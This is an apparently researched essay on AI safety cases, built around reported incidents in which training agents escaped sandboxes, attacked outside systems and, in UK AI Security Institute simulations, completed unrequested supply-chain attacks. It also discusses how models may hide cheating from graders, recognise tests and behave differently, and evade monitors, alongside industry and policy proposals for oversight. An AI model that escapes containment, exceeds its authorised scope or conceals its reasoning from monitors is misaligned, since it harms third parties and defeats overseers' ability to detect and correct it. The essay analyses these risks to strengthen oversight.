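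The company therefore can't yet support its claim. It could move the monitoring to separate machines, find the flaw behind the one successful escape, or train the model to make fewer attempts. It would then need new evidence. The rebuttal was the most useful step because the test results looked good until somebody asked whether the two barriers could fail together.

The example also leaves out that a model changes during training, a difficulty aircraft engineers mostly don't have. Test attackers using last week's version may therefore be weaker than the agents they stand in for. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

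### What OpenAI's guidelines require

OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. They cover reinforcement learning only, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. Under the guidelines, a developer's safety case would address the model's training, containment and monitoring.

The main aim in training is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents should check the training tasks for flaws that let a model score well by cheating, and tune the graders (the systems that score its work) to penalise attempts to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out while still cheating, and monitors would lose one of their best sources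 of information.

To test containment, OpenAI recommends attacking its own sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run. This partly keeps the test attackers from being outdated. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, details the operational rules, which are more unusual for an AI company. Someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, assess the risk independently, and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Leaders in charge of a run are also held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing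 every affected run.

If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This wouldn't have sped up OpenAI's response to the escape of 20 September, when a person promptly began to review the alert. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, although its August rule allowed only 30 minutes.

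After a serious incident, researchers should rerun parts of the training under changed conditions to find out where the behaviour came from. OpenAI says it should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends.

thezvi thinks that full adoption would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, the weakness that also affects Google's critical levels. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. That is a sensible addition, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's behaviour and costs nobody anything.

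By November, OpenAI was describing a broader process with safety reviews between training, internal use and release.

### Two tests of Astra that seem to disagree

A safety case about behaviour can be no better than the behavioural tests behind it, and the public tests of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results. OpenAI built one of these tests from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. It planted "honeypots" (tempting targets that a model has no permission to attack) in the security infrastructure around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra did not try in any.

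In the simulations described in the previous section, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people will install. OpenAI's evidence, by contrast, suggests that Astra is much better behaved than Sol.

Both results can be correct. One reason is that OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, which also depend on skill. Suppose that both models attempted the attack in 40% of the institute's runs, and that Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. The completion rates would then be 6.3% and 29.2%, even though the models were equally inclined to attack and differed only in ability. The attempt rate is invented, but the example shows why an evaluator should report attempts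 separately from completions, even if completed attacks are what matter to the targets.

Astra's greater skill could also have lowered its score in OpenAI's test. OpenAI notes that Astra solved some of the hard tasks legitimately, and a model that can do a task has less need for a workaround.

The tests also covered different situations. OpenAI had concentrated Astra's training on respecting security restrictions and staying within scope, then tested it on a situation modelled on a well-known failure. In another OpenAI test, an automated reviewer had just refused one of Astra's actions, and it never tried to get around the refusal. A model can learn to respect a clear refusal or a familiar boundary without learning to recognise boundaries in general. If that happened with Astra, the institute's scenario might have revealed a weakness that OpenAI's training and tests had both missed.

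The number of tests also limits how much a clean result can show. By the calculation for failed tests, a clean result in 100 independent tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. That is still far below Sol's 56%, so the improvement on this test is real. But in a training run with tens of thousands of agents, a 3% rate could mean hundreds of attempts.

The institute's result should carry more weight in a decision about safety, because a claim that a model stays within its authorised scope has to hold in settings its developer didn't choose. A bad result from one well-designed test refutes the general claim, so OpenAI's clean result supports only a narrower claim about situations like the one it tested.

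### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could distort either result. A model that recognises a honeypot may leave it alone and still attack a similar target in real work. In April, an agent inside the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox worked out from its surroundings who was running it.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much recognition it would take to hide a problem. Let *p* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the rate that testers observe is

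(1 − *r*) × *p*

Suppose again that Astra had a clean run of 100 tests, so that the observed rate could be as high as 3%. Astra would have to recognise about 95% of the tests to have the same underlying rate as Sol, 56%, but only 70% to have an underlying rate of 10%. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement unless Astra recognises nearly every test, but it could more easily hide a smaller problem.

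Test results can also look worse than a model's conduct at work, because a model that believes it's in a simulation may attack, thinking nothing real is at stake. This might explain some of the attacks the institute saw. The explanation offers little reassurance, since Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests whose instructions said the targets were simulated.

OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. This is sound, because a clean result means little once models recognise tests often enough. However, the easiest way to measure recognition is to look for it in a model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in records of real use, and a large difference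 would itself be a warning.

### The proposals of November 2026

If one company waits for better evidence while others go ahead, it may fall behind without making anyone safer. In November, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways to place the same burden on every company.

In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, according to Anews. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles. The first is that how intelligent AI becomes relative to people should be subject to limits that can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient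 safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold.

Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. They chose this criterion because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It is also a good choice because most of the safety measures OpenAI introduced after July rely on monitors, so if monitoring fails, much of the other evidence fails too.

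They propose measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, on geometric average, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures over time.

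A model can't easily reach a perfect score on perplexity, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki admitted, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that models split text into pieces in different ways. If a model gives each correct word a probability of one in 16, its perplexity is 16 per word. If it splits every word into two equally predictable pieces, its perplexity is 4 per piece, though its predictions are no better. Pachocki also conceded that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. For instance, the better scaffolding that the Naptime researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo would not have changed its perplexity.

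Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot.

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few hours before OpenAI's essay. His five principles for legislation would give government a much larger role. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing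 the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that any federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from liability for the harm they cause.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to show | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Agreed improvements in monitoring before each threshold | Developers, by agreement |
| Altman and Brockman | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Developers, under common standards; no named verifier |
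| Amodei | Acceptable results in independent tests, then a waiting period | Public agencies or licensed third parties, under law |

Amodei also said that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that quotes Amodei's essay at length. Both holds put the burden on Anthropic to show that it's ready, but it hasn't published what would count as ready, so the holds are hard to tell apart from ordinary delays.

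### Who checks the evidence

To check such promises, Amodei had proposed in the first part of his essay, in September, that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

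Embedded evaluators could see things that no outside test would reveal. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal channels in June might have noticed that agents had built a message board, and could have asked why the test was still running. Embedded evaluators could also confirm that a delayed training run hadn't started. By late November, though, thezvi thought the promise had not "entirely survived contact with reality". The companies were letting evaluators in, but without an employee's full access, to protect their intellectual property.

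Auditors would check whether a developer's practice matches its documents. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should have enough access to verify a safety case. Amodei wants independent audits of risk assessments, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and "sufficient safeguards" is too vague to serve as one. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could define the missing terms, but the companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

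The disagreement over Astra is a strong argument for government testers, even though they are further from the company and see less of its training, because an outside test found behaviour that OpenAI's honeypots had not. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI supports international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and sees a role for CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But government tests and audits will do little unless somebody can act on a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute published its findings on Astra more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing the model.

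A court could also decide whether training may continue. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. He cited calls by OpenAI's leaders to slow down. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company.

### Cost, competition and self-interest

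Some critics think the new burden of proof is still too light. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, complained that OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. He would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. No developer could give an absolute guarantee, so taken literally this condition would end frontier training. thezvi answers that some expected damage is acceptable if it is bounded and the company can pay for it. That reasoning works for a broken server, but not for the disasters these policies are mainly about, which no company could pay for.

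The opposite complaint is that developers lose too much ground to competitors by waiting. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up half its lead. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

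Common rules would reduce this cost, but they are hard to agree on. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support. As of September, neither of the governments that mattered most, the United States and China, seemed willing to provide it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

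The hardest objection to dismiss is that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's second essay came 11 days after Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on schedule, ten days before the listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. By contrast, Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, which Amodei said probably lost it much of its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would let the incumbents write the law and keep out competitors. He adds that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who would control the off switch.

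A company can benefit from a rule and still be right about it, so its motive alone is weak evidence against the rule. The objections are still relevant to how the rule should work. If outsiders could check when a training run starts, they would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for a delay. If regulators had to publish their reasons for blocking a model and companies could appeal, Le Pogam's officials would also carry a burden of proof. And if the rule applied only to models above a high capability threshold, it would spare most small competitors, though not one trying to catch up with the frontier.
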